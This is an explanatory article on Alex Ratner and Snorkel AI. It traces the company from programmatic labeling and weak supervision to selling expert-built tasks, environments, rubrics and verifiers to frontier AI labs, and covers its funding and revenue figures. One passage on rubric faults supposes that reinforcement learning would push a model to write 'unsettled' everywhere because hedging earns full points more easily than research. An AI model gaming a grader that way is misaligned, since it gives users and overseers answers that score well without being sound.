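# Alex Ratner's shift from programmatic labeling to expert data for frontier AI labs

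## Programmatic labeling and the message "beyond hand-labeled data"

Alex Ratner is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of Snorkel AI, a California company that makes software and data for training AI models. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University under Christopher Ré, started the open-source Snorkel project there, and in 2019 turned it into a company with Ré and three other colleagues. Snorkel AI became known for software that labels data with rules instead of by hand. In 2025 it began selling finished datasets, made with human experts, to the developers of the most capable AI models.

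Much of the machine learning of the 2010s depended on labeled examples. To build a program that spots abnormal chest X-rays, engineers needed thousands of X-rays already marked with the right answer. Marking examples one at a time is called hand labeling. It is manageable for pictures of cats and dogs, which anyone can label, but very expensive for X-rays that only a radiologist can read. Ratner ran into this problem as a graduate student. According to *How Snorkel's Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*, a profile published by Greylock, one of the company's investors, he arrived at Stanford's AI lab in 2014 meaning to work on algorithms, but genomics researchers and radiologists on campus kept asking for help with labeling. He and his colleagues ignored them at first, but in the summer of 2015 Ré suggested that Ratner look into the requests as an "afternoon project".

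### From rules to labels

The project's first answer was *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), which proposed that experts write down their labeling rules and let a computer apply them. Each rule becomes a labeling function, a short piece of code that looks at an example and either votes for a label or abstains. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the full system and appeared at a database conference in 2018, gives the example of searching for medical sentences that report that a chemical causes a disease. One function checks whether the word "causes" stands between the two names. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first, votes "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing. Another function looks the pair up in a database of known chemical effects.

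Rules like these are often wrong, and they contradict each other. Training a model on labels from such noisy, cheap sources is called weak supervision, and researchers had practiced it for years before Snorkel. The Stanford group added a general way to combine the sources, using a statistical model called the label model that estimates how accurate each function is and weights its votes accordingly.

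Suppose three functions vote on whether a sentence reports a harmful effect, and "yes" and "no" are equally common in the data. The functions are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. On one sentence, the first votes "yes" and the other two vote "no". A majority vote gives "no", but the label model multiplies odds. The first function is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely to vote "yes" when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no". The other two votes favor "no" by factors of 0.7/0.3 = 2.333 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds for "yes" are therefore 4/(2.333 × 1.5) = 1.14, so the label model gives "yes" a probability of 53%.

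The label model passes on that probability instead of a flat "yes". In the last step, an ordinary model, such as a neural network, trains on the probabilities. This sentence counts as 53% yes and 47% no, so it has little effect on the network in either direction. The network is needed because the rules cover so little. It processes whole sentences, so it can learn wording that tends to accompany the rules but doesn't appear in any of them. Ratner and colleagues describe a sentence about muscle weakness "after magnesium administration". All 33 of their labeling functions abstained on it, but the trained network classified it correctly.

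### Finding the accuracies without an answer key

Nobody has the true labels to check against, so the 80%, 70% and 60% figures have to be estimated from how often the functions agree. *Fast and Three-rious*, a later paper by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), gives the clearest derivation.

A yes vote counts as +1 and a no vote as −1, and the unknown true label is coded the same way. A function's vote times the true label is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the function is right with probability p, this product averages a = 2p − 1, so the three functions above have a = 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. When these products for two functions are multiplied together, the true label appears twice and drops out because its square is 1, which leaves the product of the two votes. If the functions' errors are independent, the average product of the two votes, M, is a₁ × a₂, and anyone can compute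 M from the votes alone.

In the example the first two functions agree on 62% of sentences, which makes M₁₂ = 0.24. The first and third agree on 56% (M₁₃ = 0.12), the second and third on 54% (M₂₃ = 0.08). Three equations then settle three unknowns:

a₁ = √(M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃) = √(0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6

That gives p = 0.8, the accuracy assumed at the start. The square root could be positive or negative, since three functions that are reliably wrong would agree as often as three that are reliably right. The method must therefore assume that the functions are, on average, better than chance.

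The original system had no such formula, so in 2016 Ratner and colleagues estimated the accuracies by maximum likelihood, adjusting them in small steps until the observed votes became as probable as possible. The 2017 version alternated those steps with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws random values for the unknown quantities. Fu and colleagues found that, on simpler tasks, their closed-form method was 170 times faster on average and produced labels that were as good or better.

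This approach assumes that the functions' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. In practice, people violate this assumption by writing two variants of the same text pattern or drawing on two databases with overlapping content. Ratner and colleagues describe ten functions, five of which always vote identically and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes independence treats the agreement among the five identical functions as evidence that they are accurate. It therefore rates them 100% accurate and the other five 50% accurate. To address this, Snorkel added an algorithm that looks for correlated pairs of functions in the votes and includes those correlations in the model. For 100 functions and 10,000 examples, it selected the pairs in 15 seconds, while estimating every possible correlation took about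 45 minutes.

The 2016 paper also contains a theorem that made the method much more appealing. With a fixed set of labeling functions, the final model's error falls as *unlabeled* data grows, at the same rate as it normally would with labeled data. The theorem holds only under demanding conditions, including that the example's other features add no information about the label beyond what the votes provide.

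### What the early experiments found

*Data Programming* compared the label model with the team's older practice, in which a script applied the rules in a fixed order and kept the first label. With the same rules, weighing the votes raised the F1 score by 2.34 points on average. F1, scored here out of 100, combines the share of a model's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. At a hackathon, a handful of bioinformatics researchers with no labeled training set wrote labeling functions for a disease tagger in under eight hours. Their model came within 10 points of one trained on hand labels.

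The *Snorkel* paper went further and set the method against hand-labeled training sets on four tasks.

| Task | Measure | Snorkel | Hand-labeled training set | Training examples | Hand-labeled examples for development and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals causing diseases | F1 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 8,272 | 5,508 |
| Married couples in the news | F1 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 22,195 | 5,493 |
| Abnormal lung X-rays | AUC | 72.0 | 76.2 | 3,851 | 770 |
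| Mood of tweets about weather | Accuracy | 65.6 | 68.8 | 505 | 127 |

AUC is the percent chance that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. Snorkel tied once and fell slightly short three times, with an average shortfall of 3.6%. That is a strong result for labels that took far less human time. The tweet task was unusual because its "labeling functions" were 102 crowd workers, each treated as one noisy voter, so hand labels were a valid input to the system from early on.

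The paper's best-known numbers come from a user study. On the first day of a two-day workshop, fifteen biomedical researchers had seven hours to learn Snorkel and write functions that find married couples in news articles, with 2.5 of those hours spent writing. All of them could program in Python, but one declined to write any functions and was left out of the analysis. For comparison, the team divided labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers into 15 sets of about 2,500, the number a person could produce in seven hours at ten seconds per label. Models built from the participants' functions averaged 30.4 F1, compared with 20.9 for models built from the hand-labeled sets, which is the 45.5% improvement reported in the abstract. Eight participants matched or beat the hand-labeled models, and participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7.

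The abstract also reports that experts built models "2.8× faster". Seven hours divided by 2.5 is 2.8, so the figure apparently excludes the time spent on instruction. More importantly, the study did not compare an expert's rules with the same expert's labels. The hand labels came from crowd workers, and recognizing a married couple in a news story takes no special training. The study did show that newcomers could use the method within a day, but skill still mattered a lot, as functions written by Snorkel's own developers reached 54.2 on the same task.

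The networks in these experiments were small by present standards, so the margins are not a reliable forecast for current models. The approach did spread. *Software 2.0 and Data Programming* (Fu and Orr, 2020), written from Ré's lab, listed Gmail, Google search products and AI products at Apple among its users. Researchers are still extending it. *DALL* (2026) combines data programming with large language models and active learning, in which software picks the examples most worth labeling by hand.

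### What "beyond hand-labeled data" claimed

Ré (2017) used the slogan before Ratner did, as the subtitle of *Snorkel: Beyond Hand-Labeled Data*, a contribution to a conference in Sydney that August. Ratner (2018) subtitled a February 2018 workshop talk, *Snorkel + Data Programming*, "Beyond Hand-Labeled Training Data". The best-known version came later that year, when Ré (2018) used the phrase again in an invited piece, *Software 2.0 and Snorkel*. "Software 2.0" is the researcher Andrej Karpathy's term for programs whose behavior comes from training rather than handwritten code. Ré argued that if training data replaces code, people should be able to program it, "instead of tediously hand-labeling individual data items".

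How much hand labeling this message ruled out varied by occasion. As a research aim, it ruled out all hand labeling, but only for training data. On his academic page, Ratner asks whether users can train models "without any hand-labeled training data". Snorkel always relied on a small hand-labeled development set, for checking functions and tuning the final model, and a separate hand-labeled test set that nobody looks at while building. The *Snorkel* paper describes these sets as potentially orders of magnitude smaller than the training set. That was true for hospital records, with about 1,500 labeled examples and 225,607 unlabeled ones, but not for the chemical task, as the table shows. People still decided by hand what counted as a correct answer, and there was no other way to measure whether the method worked.

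Ratner complained that hand-labeling wasted what experts know. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020), he called it "almost insulting" to ask specialists to sit and label 10,000 data points. He said a doctor should be able to tell the system what on the X-ray led to the diagnosis, such as a blob or a jagged edge, and not just answer yes or no. He also conceded that "no technology works everywhere".

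Ratner criticized hand labeling more harshly once he had a product to sell. Snorkel AI came out of stealth in July 2020 with $15 million in funding and Snorkel Flow, a platform on which companies write labeling functions in code or through a point-and-click interface, train a model on the result, and revise the functions where the model makes mistakes. In the company's launch announcement, Ratner criticized competing products that "rely on armies of human labelers". In his own launch post for Snorkel AI, *Putting Data First in ML Development* (2020), he called hand labeling as a way of teaching models "ridiculously broken" and promised training data "as good as or better than hand-labeled data". This promise went further than the published comparisons, in which programmatic labeling tied with hand labeling once and narrowly lost three times. In the same post, he described the company's founding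 premise more carefully, as doing better than labeling data "entirely by hand", and noted that Snorkel Flow would also accept hand labels where a customer had them.

By August 2021 the slogan had become marketing copy in a product brief titled *AI Beyond Hand-Labeling* (2021). That month the company raised $85 million at a valuation of $1 billion in a round led by the venture firm Addition and the asset manager BlackRock, bringing its total funding to $135 million. Ratner's post on the round (Snorkel AI, 2021) says bluntly that labeling and managing data manually was "simply not a feasible path forward". *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion* (Vanian, 2021) quotes him more mildly on the need to move beyond "a totally manual way of data labeling", and describes his target customers as big companies that did not want contract workers handling their data. Banks and insurers were concerned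 about privacy as well as cost.

The customer results from these years deserve caution. The 2020 announcement reports that a top-three US bank reached over 99% accuracy in under 24 hours, while the 2021 brief reports that a top-three US bank reached 90% in 24 hours. These may be separate projects, but neither document describes how accuracy was measured.

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, nearly all of Snorkel's early sales conversations stopped, Ratner told Greylock, because companies assumed that a chatbot could build their datasets and train their models for them. He replied that even the smartest model would lack knowledge of a company's private data, objectives and standards. Sales recovered by the last quarter of 2023. By then he was arguing that companies needed specialized data at all, whether rules or people produced the labels.

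## What Snorkel now sells to AI labs, and when it changed

Snorkel AI put its data service on general sale in May 2025, and that September it cut staff to concentrate on the service. Before May 2025, it had already announced tools in its Snorkel Flow software for testing a large language model on a customer's own use case and for fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Customers using these tools still made their own data.

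### From software to finished datasets

On May 29, 2025, Snorkel announced $100 million of new funding at a $1.3 billion valuation, together with two products. Snorkel Evaluate was software that companies could use to build their own tests for AI systems. With Expert Data-as-a-Service, Snorkel made the datasets itself, using outside specialists, and delivered them finished. Ratner wrote in his launch post, Snorkel AI's *Building the data development platform for specialized AI* (2025), that the service was "already powering leading LLM developers", so the first sales came before the announcement. The datasets covered coding, expert knowledge in thousands of fields, material that mixes text with images or video, and the work of agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out many steps on their own.

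Still, Ratner addressed that post mainly to large companies and put the data service second, after the evaluation software. The customer results he gave were also for the evaluation software. Rox, a startup that makes AI agents for sales teams, had used the software to build automated graders that were over 99% accurate, up from 75% with a basic language-model grader. Snorkel AI's (2025) summary of a Forbes article on the funding described the company as moving from data labeling to AI evaluation. The launch was in May 2025, but these announcements give little sign that Snorkel had decided to stop being mainly a software company.

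The decision is much clearer in September. Business Insider's *AI training unicorn Snorkel AI just laid off 13% of its workforce* (September 19, 2025) reported that Snorkel had laid off 31 of its 240 employees as it shifted toward data-as-a-service and away from older business areas. The cuts fell hardest on software engineering and mostly spared AI and research roles. The global head of business development and the director of AI solutions engineering also lost their jobs. These cuts suggest that Snorkel no longer expected software to remain its main product.

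These two dates explain a conflict in later accounts. *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Ratner wrote that Snorkel had launched the data service "nearly a year ago". *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on a Reuters interview with Ratner, puts the launch in September. But the service was already on sale in May 2025. Ratner is probably counting from when the company reorganized around it.

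By November 2026, the menu on Snorkel's website, which published Sobel's (2026) comparison of two AI models, *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, listed "data development" and "specialized agents" as the company's capabilities and did not mention Snorkel Flow. Snorkel may still offer the software, since the conference page for a Snorkel talk, Feyzkhanov's *From Agent Traces to Agent Simulations*, includes both Snorkel Flow and Snorkel Evaluate among the company's products.

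### What a data package contains

Ratner described the new product in April 2026 in Bronsdon's *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap*, an episode of the podcast *Chain of Thought*. A year or two earlier, he said, the data for testing or teaching a model was like a multiple-choice test, and a vendor needed to supply only questions and an answer key. He said it is now more like telling a student to look things up on the library computer and write a book report. The vendor has to supply a task, an environment to work in, a rubric (a written list of grading criteria), a verifier that applies the rubric, and usually a reference answer.

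Ratner's main example was Big Law Bench, a legal benchmark on which Snorkel worked with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Its research tasks pose a complicated legal question, and the model has to search for sources, check citations and return an answer that may run to several pages. Ratner first said such a task might take a person "five, 10, 15 hours", and later said 10 to 15 hours for a lawyer. He credited Harvey's research team with the benchmark and said that even the best models struggled with it.

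In an invented task of the same kind, a company that has bought a rival's business wants to know whether it can enforce the rival's noncompete agreements with its sales staff. The staff work in three states with different laws.

| Part | What it does | In the invented legal task |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tells the model what to produce | Write a memo, with citations, on whether the buyer can enforce the agreements in each state |
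| Environment | Simulates a workplace, with tools | A folder holding the sale contract and the staff agreements, and a search tool for statutes and court decisions |
| Reference answer | Gives an example of good work | A memo by an experienced employment lawyer |
| Rubric | Lists what earns points | 2 points for checking whether the sale transferred the agreements, 3 for the right conclusion in each state (one point per state), 3 for finding a recent decision that changed one state's rule, 2 for citations that support the memo's claims |
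| Verifier | Applies the rubric | A program that checks that each cited case exists, and a lawyer or language model that scores the rest |

Grading requires a rubric as well as a reference answer, because two good lawyers could write very different memos and both be right. A program that compared a model's memo with the reference word by word would mark down sound work. The rubric lists what any good memo must contain. An environment can also include simulated people, such as a client who answers questions or changes the instructions halfway through.

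Ratner argued that a vendor has to design the task and the environment together. In the legal example, the points for the recent court decision are useless if the search tool cannot find it, and too easy to earn if the folder contains a note about it. A realistic environment would also include the older decision, so that a careless researcher could find it and stop there.

Ratner said such work is harder to measure than an exam question because a model must take in more material, complete more steps, and produce something more complex. The legal memo is demanding in all three respects, whereas a competition math problem can be extremely hard and still fit in a paragraph, with a single number as its answer. He also argued more broadly that people's ability to build agents has outrun their ability to measure them, which he calls the "evaluation gap". He has a commercial interest in that diagnosis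 because Snorkel sells the measurements, but long memos are in fact difficult to grade.

### How one package serves both testing and training

Ratner said that customers need the same package "for either evaluation or for tuning". In an evaluation, the model attempts the task and the verifier scores the result, but the model doesn't change. For example, a model that writes a sound memo but misses the recent court decision would get 7 points out of 10. From scores on many tasks, a customer can tell which of two models is better and where each one fails.

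In Sobel's coding example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 71% of first attempts at 26 Snorkel tasks, compared with 53% for Fable 5.1, and failures partway through a run nearly disappeared. The drop in those failures is more useful to a developer than the overall success rate because it shows where the model improved. But with only 26 tasks, the gain in first-attempt success amounts to about five tasks.

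In training, developers use the scores to change the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and gets feedback on the result without first seeing a correct answer. In one common version, the model attempts the same task several times. If four memos score 9, 7, 4 and 4, the average is 6, so the first two are 3 points and 1 point above average, and the other two are each 2 points below. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the choices behind the above-average memos more likely and those behind the below-average ones less likely. Developers can also use the reference answer directly, as an example for the model to imitate.

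If all four memos scored 10, or all four scored 0, every difference from the average would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. This is why difficulty matters so much to Snorkel's customers. Ratner said most of what Snorkel makes is valuable only if it exposes something current models do badly, and sometimes this is "the only thing we get paid for". Snorkel also sells a ready-made line, the Snorkel Data Series, whose datasets are sorted by difficulty, according to the page for Feyzkhanov.

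A lab can't use the same tasks for both training and testing. A model trained on the three-state question may score 10 on it without being any better at legal research. Labs therefore need separate sets, and new tasks as models master the old ones, which helps Snorkel get repeat business.

### How Snorkel makes the packages

Snorkel works with tens of thousands of specialists in fields such as programming, law and medicine, whom it recruits as "expert contributors" through its website. They design the scenarios and grading criteria. Thousands of specialized AI models then do much of the quality checking, according to 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Ratner told *Chain of Thought* that software and models speed up every stage, from generating tasks and environments to reviewing them, and that Snorkel produces thousands of datasets and environments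 a week.

Ratner argued that producing data for labs takes both people and machines. He said experts working alone are too slow and often guess wrong about where a model will fail, so someone has to try the tasks on actual models. Models working alone can't fill the gaps in their own knowledge. Ratner compared this to asking a student to write the curriculum for a subject they have never studied. He made an exception for distillation, in which a larger model produces training data for a smaller one. In the interview that 張 relays, he predicted that for the foreseeable future, people will help produce all the data labs use, and all of it will also need automation.

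Ratner estimated that 40% to 50% of the time spent on a data point or environment goes into review and quality control, which he called "basically labeling". He did not divide that time between people and software, so the estimate doesn't show how much human labor the automation saves. He also called Snorkel's quality standard "uniquely high" but did not give an error rate.

Snorkel also checks the rubric itself for faults. Rubrics can run to several pages, and Deutscher reports that when two reviewers give the same answer different scores, the cause is usually an inconsistency in the criteria. In the legal example, a memo might reach clear conclusions for two states and call the law in the third "unsettled". One reviewer might award all 3 points for conclusions and the other only 2, though both may have read the memo carefully. The rubric doesn't specify whether "unsettled" counts as a conclusion,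 so Snorkel would need to rewrite it, perhaps to give the point only if the memo explains which courts disagree and which view is likely to prevail.

Such a repair matters even more in training than in testing. If "unsettled" earns full points, reinforcement learning will push the model toward writing it everywhere, since hedging is easier than research. But comparing reviewers catches only the faults they disagree about. If the lawyer who wrote the rubric overlooked the recent court decision and both reviewers trust the rubric, they will agree on the wrong score. The original Snorkel system had much the same problem when its labeling functions shared errors.

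Snorkel charges for the data it delivers, not for the hours people spend on it. According to 張, Ratner explains that this lets the company pay experts more and still keep a healthy margin. This pricing also puts more risk on Snorkel, which may have to absorb the cost of a task that turns out to be too easy.

### The 2026 funding round and the revenue figures

Ratner said in April 2026 that Snorkel worked with "pretty much all the major frontier labs", meaning the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. He declined to discuss specific work for customers. Anthropic's head of revenue, Kate Jensen, endorsed Snorkel's approach to evaluation in the May 2025 announcement, and OpenAI's partner listing, *Snorkel AI*, describes the company as a builder of agents for businesses and government agencies. Neither statement shows that the lab buys Snorkel's data.

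On September 22, 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, in a round led by the venture firms Insight Partners and S32. With the $237 million that Snorkel had reported raising by May 2025, the total is $587 million. Evertiq's *Snorkel raises $350 million to scale data factory for frontier AI* (2026) lists the plans for the money, which include more production capacity, new subject areas and more open research. The open research includes a grant program for public benchmarks, which Snorkel started with $3 million and had expanded to a $30 million commitment by November.

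張 puts Snorkel's annualized revenue run rate that week at over $350 million in one place and over $375 million in another, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Both figures can be true, but the larger is more exact, because Ratner wrote that Snorkel had crossed $375 million that same week. He also wrote that the company had grown "over 18 times" since launching the data service, which fits the starting figure, since $375 million divided by 18 is $20.8 million. His April forecast of roughly tenfold growth over the eight or nine months to the end of the quarter fits too, because growing from $20 million to $375 million in a year at a constant monthly rate would mean a ninefold increase after nine months.

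All these numbers come from Ratner or his company, so their agreement shows he has been consistent but can't replace audited accounts. It is also unclear what the $20 million covers. 張 presents it as the whole company's run rate but applies the 18-fold growth only to the data service. If both are right, Snorkel's software was bringing in very little by September 2025, which would help explain the layoffs.

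A run rate also scales recent sales, such as one month's, up to twelve months, so a fast-growing company's run rate is much larger than its revenue over the preceding year. A rate of $375 million corresponds to about $31 million a month. If Snorkel grew from $20 million by a constant percentage each month, its revenue for the whole year would have been only about $120 million. In April Ratner himself mocked startups that sell a quickly built environment to ten labs, after which "they annualize the number, they go raise a series A".

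A run rate at that level is plausible. 張 cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each frontier lab spends about $1 billion a year on human-made training data, so a few large contracts would reach it. Snorkel's valuation has risen by a factor of 2.7 since May 2025, far less than its run rate, which suggests investors either had already priced in much of the growth or doubt that sales to a few labs will last. The company expected to become profitable in 2026, but that depended on automation holding down the cost of making the data.

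## Whether the new business contradicts the old message

Snorkel now depends on the kind of human work it attacked in its early marketing, so the new business does contradict that marketing. The business is easier to reconcile with the research, because Ratner and his Stanford colleagues always wanted to use what experts know and objected to having to collect it one label at a time.

### Two readings of the change

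Snorkel's new business can be read as a reversal because the company promised an alternative to hand labeling and now sells hand-labeled data. In 2020 GV, Alphabet's venture fund and an early investor in Snorkel, described the founders' idea as moving the cost of labeling from "armies of contract workers" to developers who would write labeling functions. Snorkel now recruits tens of thousands of outside specialists and has laid off some of its software engineers. Ratner told *Chain of Thought* in April 2026 that "data labeling is still a huge part of what we do."

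Ratner acknowledged that Snorkel's current work is "quite a bit different" from what it did at the start, but said that "the through line is data". That claim is too vague to test, since almost any company that helps train AI could say the same. More specifically, he said that for 15 years he has researched how to put experts at the center and use software to speed up everything around them. Experts using the old product wrote rules that the software applied to thousands of examples, while those working with Snorkel today design hard tasks that software helps to produce and review. 張 also presents the new business as an application of Snorkel's older techniques, but gives no example of the new product using one.

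Ratner's argument for combining experts and software has four premises:

1. Simple labels from large crowds of workers no longer have value for frontier models.
2. Data is valuable where models still fail.
3. A model cannot supply knowledge it lacks.
4. People working alone cannot reach the scale and complexity that labs need.

He concludes that all data for frontier labs needs both people and automation, a view he repeated to Reuters in September 2026.

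### Have simple labels lost their value?

Ratner described the older data vendors as huge networks of people who could mark a traffic light as red or green, or say whether a chatbot's reply sounded good. "That era is done, that data is not valuable anymore," he said. He has an interest in saying so, because he also said Snorkel was replacing those vendors. Still, the claim is plausible for traffic lights, because a frontier model can already tell red from green and would learn very little from another million such labels.

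It is less plausible for everything that non-specialists know. In the same interview, the host, Conor Bronsdon, brought up the delivery company DoorDash, which had announced in March 2026 that it would pay its couriers to record audio, video and photos for training AI and robots. Bronsdon suggested that couriers are experts at finding their way around the real world. Ratner's list of expert fields included gardening and woodworking as well as law and finance. If "expert" is defined that broadly, it covers anyone who can do something that models can't, and the first premise becomes a special case of the second. Simple labels lost their value because models learned to produce them, and the same could happen to a lawyer's work.

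### How long does a hard task stay valuable?

If labs pay mainly for tasks that current models fail, each new model makes some of Snorkel's existing tasks less valuable. Sobel's comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, in which first-attempt success rose from 53% to 71%, gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. Snorkel gave each model five attempts at 30 expert-designed coding tasks, then compared results on the 26 tasks where both models had at least three attempts without a fault in the test setup.

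| Result across a model's valid attempts | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 6 tasks | 15 tasks |
| Passed sometimes | 12 tasks | 6 tasks |
| Never passed | 8 tasks | 5 tasks |

The middle row matters most for reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing when all its attempts at a task get the same score. By that measure, one update cut the number of useful tasks from 12 to 6. The true drop may be smaller, because three to five attempts per task is a small sample. A model that passes a task 80% of the time has a one-in-three chance of passing it five times in a row, so Fable 5.2 could probably still learn from some of the 15 tasks in the top row.

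Even some tasks that had looked far out of reach soon became solvable. Fable 5.2 solved five tasks that Fable 5.1 had failed on every attempt, and it passed two of them every time. Snorkel had tested Fable 5.1 in September, only two months earlier.

Fable 5.1 failed on 46.9% of first attempts and Fable 5.2 on 28.6%, a 39% reduction. At the same rate of improvement, failures would fall to about 17% after one more update and 11% after two. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest. But the result suggests that many hard tasks lose much of their value within months.

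A task can also become easier without the model learning anything about its subject. Many of Fable 5.1's attempts ended partway through because it garbled a large file or a tool call failed, often when the work was close to correct. Fixing such faults makes many tasks easier at once. Most of the remaining failures came from planning and reasoning. In Snorkel's reviews of Fable 5.2's failed attempts, 96% of 295 demonstrations of skill were rated adequate or strong, and the model often carried out a bad plan competently. New tasks would therefore need to test planning more than execution.

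Solved tasks are still somewhat useful for checking that a new model hasn't become worse. Fable 5.2 never solved two tasks that Fable 5.1 solved at least once, though with so few attempts this may be chance.

These results support Ratner's second premise, but they also show a difference between the two businesses. In AIM Research's *Snorkel AI Bet on Expert Data, But Can They Keep Up?* (2025), Ratner says programmatic labeling turns "months of manual labeling into hours of work" and makes the process repeatable. A bank, for example, could run its old labeling functions on next year's documents. But a legal task is of little use to a lab once its model always passes, so Snorkel's experts must keep producing new ones. Each task may also cost more to produce as models improve.

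### Can a model teach itself?

Ratner mocked the idea that a language model can generate all its own training data, comparing it to a snake eating its own tail and to a free-energy machine. He argued that model-generated data has value only if some new human expertise goes into it.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges that claim. Its system uses one language model both to invent programming exercises and to solve them. For example, the model might write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and choose the list 3, 1, 3 as input. A code interpreter runs the program and records the output, 1, 3. The model then has to predict that output without running the program, and the system checks the prediction against the interpreter's result. In other exercises the model works backward from an output to a possible input, or writes a program that fits a set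 of inputs and outputs.

The system also rewards the model for inventing exercises of the right difficulty. The reward is zero if the model always or never solves the exercise. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so the reward is 0.75 for an exercise the model solves a quarter of the time. For small programs, this automates a service that Snorkel charges for, finding a model's weaknesses. On coding and math tests, the resulting models did better overall than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

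Zhao and colleagues started from models that had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code, so human knowledge was still essential. But nobody added more of it during this stage. The models improved because the interpreter gave them correct answers that they could not reliably work out themselves. Ratner's premise is therefore too strong as stated. A model does need outside correction, but a program can sometimes provide it as well as a person can.

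How much this threatens Snorkel depends on what a program can check. Automatic checks work best in coding, and 張 says coding is also among the areas of strongest demand for Snorkel's data. Fable 5.2 already writes many of its own checks. Sobel reports that it tested its work on malformed inputs and corrupted archives, and manually counted expected results before comparing them with its output. A model that can do this reliably could also help write and grade practice tasks.

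However, an interpreter can't determine what a program should do. Ratner gave the example of a lab that wants its coding agent to get better at COBOL, an old programming language, in hospital systems. An interpreter can check that a COBOL billing program runs and adds up correctly, but somebody who knows hospitals still has to say which treatments it should bill together and what it should do when an insurer rejects a claim. Ratner also pointed out that people often change their goals as a coding project develops, so a realistic task can't always specify the right result at the start. His premise is much stronger for this kind of work than for self-contained programs, and stronger still for law, where no program can determine whether a judge would accept an argument.

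Ratner accepts distillation, which is consistent with his premise because the larger model has knowledge that the smaller one lacks. Distillation is less helpful to a lab trying to improve its most capable model, since the lab has no stronger model of its own to use as a teacher. But it does reduce how often a lab must pay for the same knowledge. A lab that buys legal data for its largest model, for example, can use that model to train several smaller ones without hiring lawyers again.

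Ratner also conceded that self-supervision "can help a little bit". The show notes on Bronsdon's site go further and call it a dead end outside narrow cases. Both use the term more narrowly than usual. Ratner was talking about models that generate their own training material, whereas self-supervision normally means learning from unlabeled data by predicting missing or upcoming parts of it, which is how language models acquire most of their general knowledge.

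### Are people alone really too slow?

Ratner's fourth premise combines a claim about scale with a claim about judgment. The claim about scale is hard to assess without knowing how much work goes into the thousands of datasets and environments Snorkel produces each week. If Snorkel made 2,000 legal research tasks a week at 10 hours each, the work would take 20,000 hours, which 10,000 experts could do without automation in two hours each. But if it made 2,000 datasets of 100 such tasks, the work would take 2 million hours, and even 50,000 experts would each need a 40-hour week to do it.

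The claim about judgment is stronger. Ratner cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. A model may win programming competitions and still fail at a dull office task with messy instructions and many steps. A lawyer therefore can't tell which of her questions are hard for a model without testing them on one.

Ratner's conclusion that data needs both people and machines requires very little automation. A vendor that hired 1,000 lawyers to write questions and tried each question on a model would satisfy it. So would a vendor whose software wrote everything and whose lawyers spent a minute approving each task. The conclusion is probably true for much of what frontier labs buy, but it fits businesses with very different amounts of human labor. Whether Snorkel has moved beyond hand labeling depends on how it divides the work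 between people and software.

### The half of the work that is checking

Ratner comes closest to answering this with his estimate that review, which he called "basically labeling", takes 40% to 50% of production time. He offered the estimate as evidence of continuity, and it does show that Snorkel still works on labeling, because a reviewer who decides whether a task meets the customer's specification is labeling it.

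But if a person makes that decision separately for each task, the work is also hand labeling in the old sense, which Stanford HAI quoted Ratner as calling "almost insulting" to specialists. He can fairly reply that reviewing 10,000 different legal tasks takes more thought than giving the same yes or no to 10,000 X-rays. It also takes far longer. The *Snorkel* paper's user study allowed ten seconds for a crowd worker's label, and a task that takes a lawyer ten hours by hand is 3,600 times as long.

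Ratner's percentage could refer to paid human time or to the total time from start to finish. In the first case, people spend nearly half their hours checking, even after software has taken over what it can. In the second, models running in the background could do much of the review. Bronsdon's show notes suggest the first reading, saying that so much of the work is still review and labeling "even with the best models in the loop", but those are not Ratner's words.

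Other accounts don't settle the division either. 中财网 gives no percentage for the models' share of the quality checking. Deutscher describes human reviewers scoring models' answers against rubrics, but also says an automated system can do the verifying. Some of the apparent conflict comes from treating two kinds of checking as one. Snorkel has to check a task before selling it, and then a person or an automated system has to grade each answer a model gives. People could do most of the first job and very little of the second.

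The new business most resembles the old one in that second job. Snorkel AI's research page, *We develop methods, benchmarks, and training systems*, describes LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well AI agents write libraries, or collections of code for other programs to use. Experts validated its 242 programming problems. Three other agents write programs with each library, and the benchmark scores those programs for correctness and simplicity. The experts only have to validate the problems once for the benchmark to grade any number of new libraries, much as a labeling function lets an expert's work cover many examples.

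Models cannot yet safely replace experts in every field. The same Snorkel AI page describes MedPAIR, a dataset that compares which sentences physicians and language models label as relevant in clinical questions. They agree on only 50% to 60% of the labels. How much of the disagreement reflects model error depends on how often physicians agree with each other. If they often disagree, human review is less reliable too.

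### Bank documents and legal memos

Programmatic labeling works best when each example has one right label. Greylock describes Snorkel's early work for a large bank preparing for the end of LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark used in many loans and other contracts. Vanian gives a similar example from 2021, in which financial firms sort documents by keyword and their experts decide the labels.

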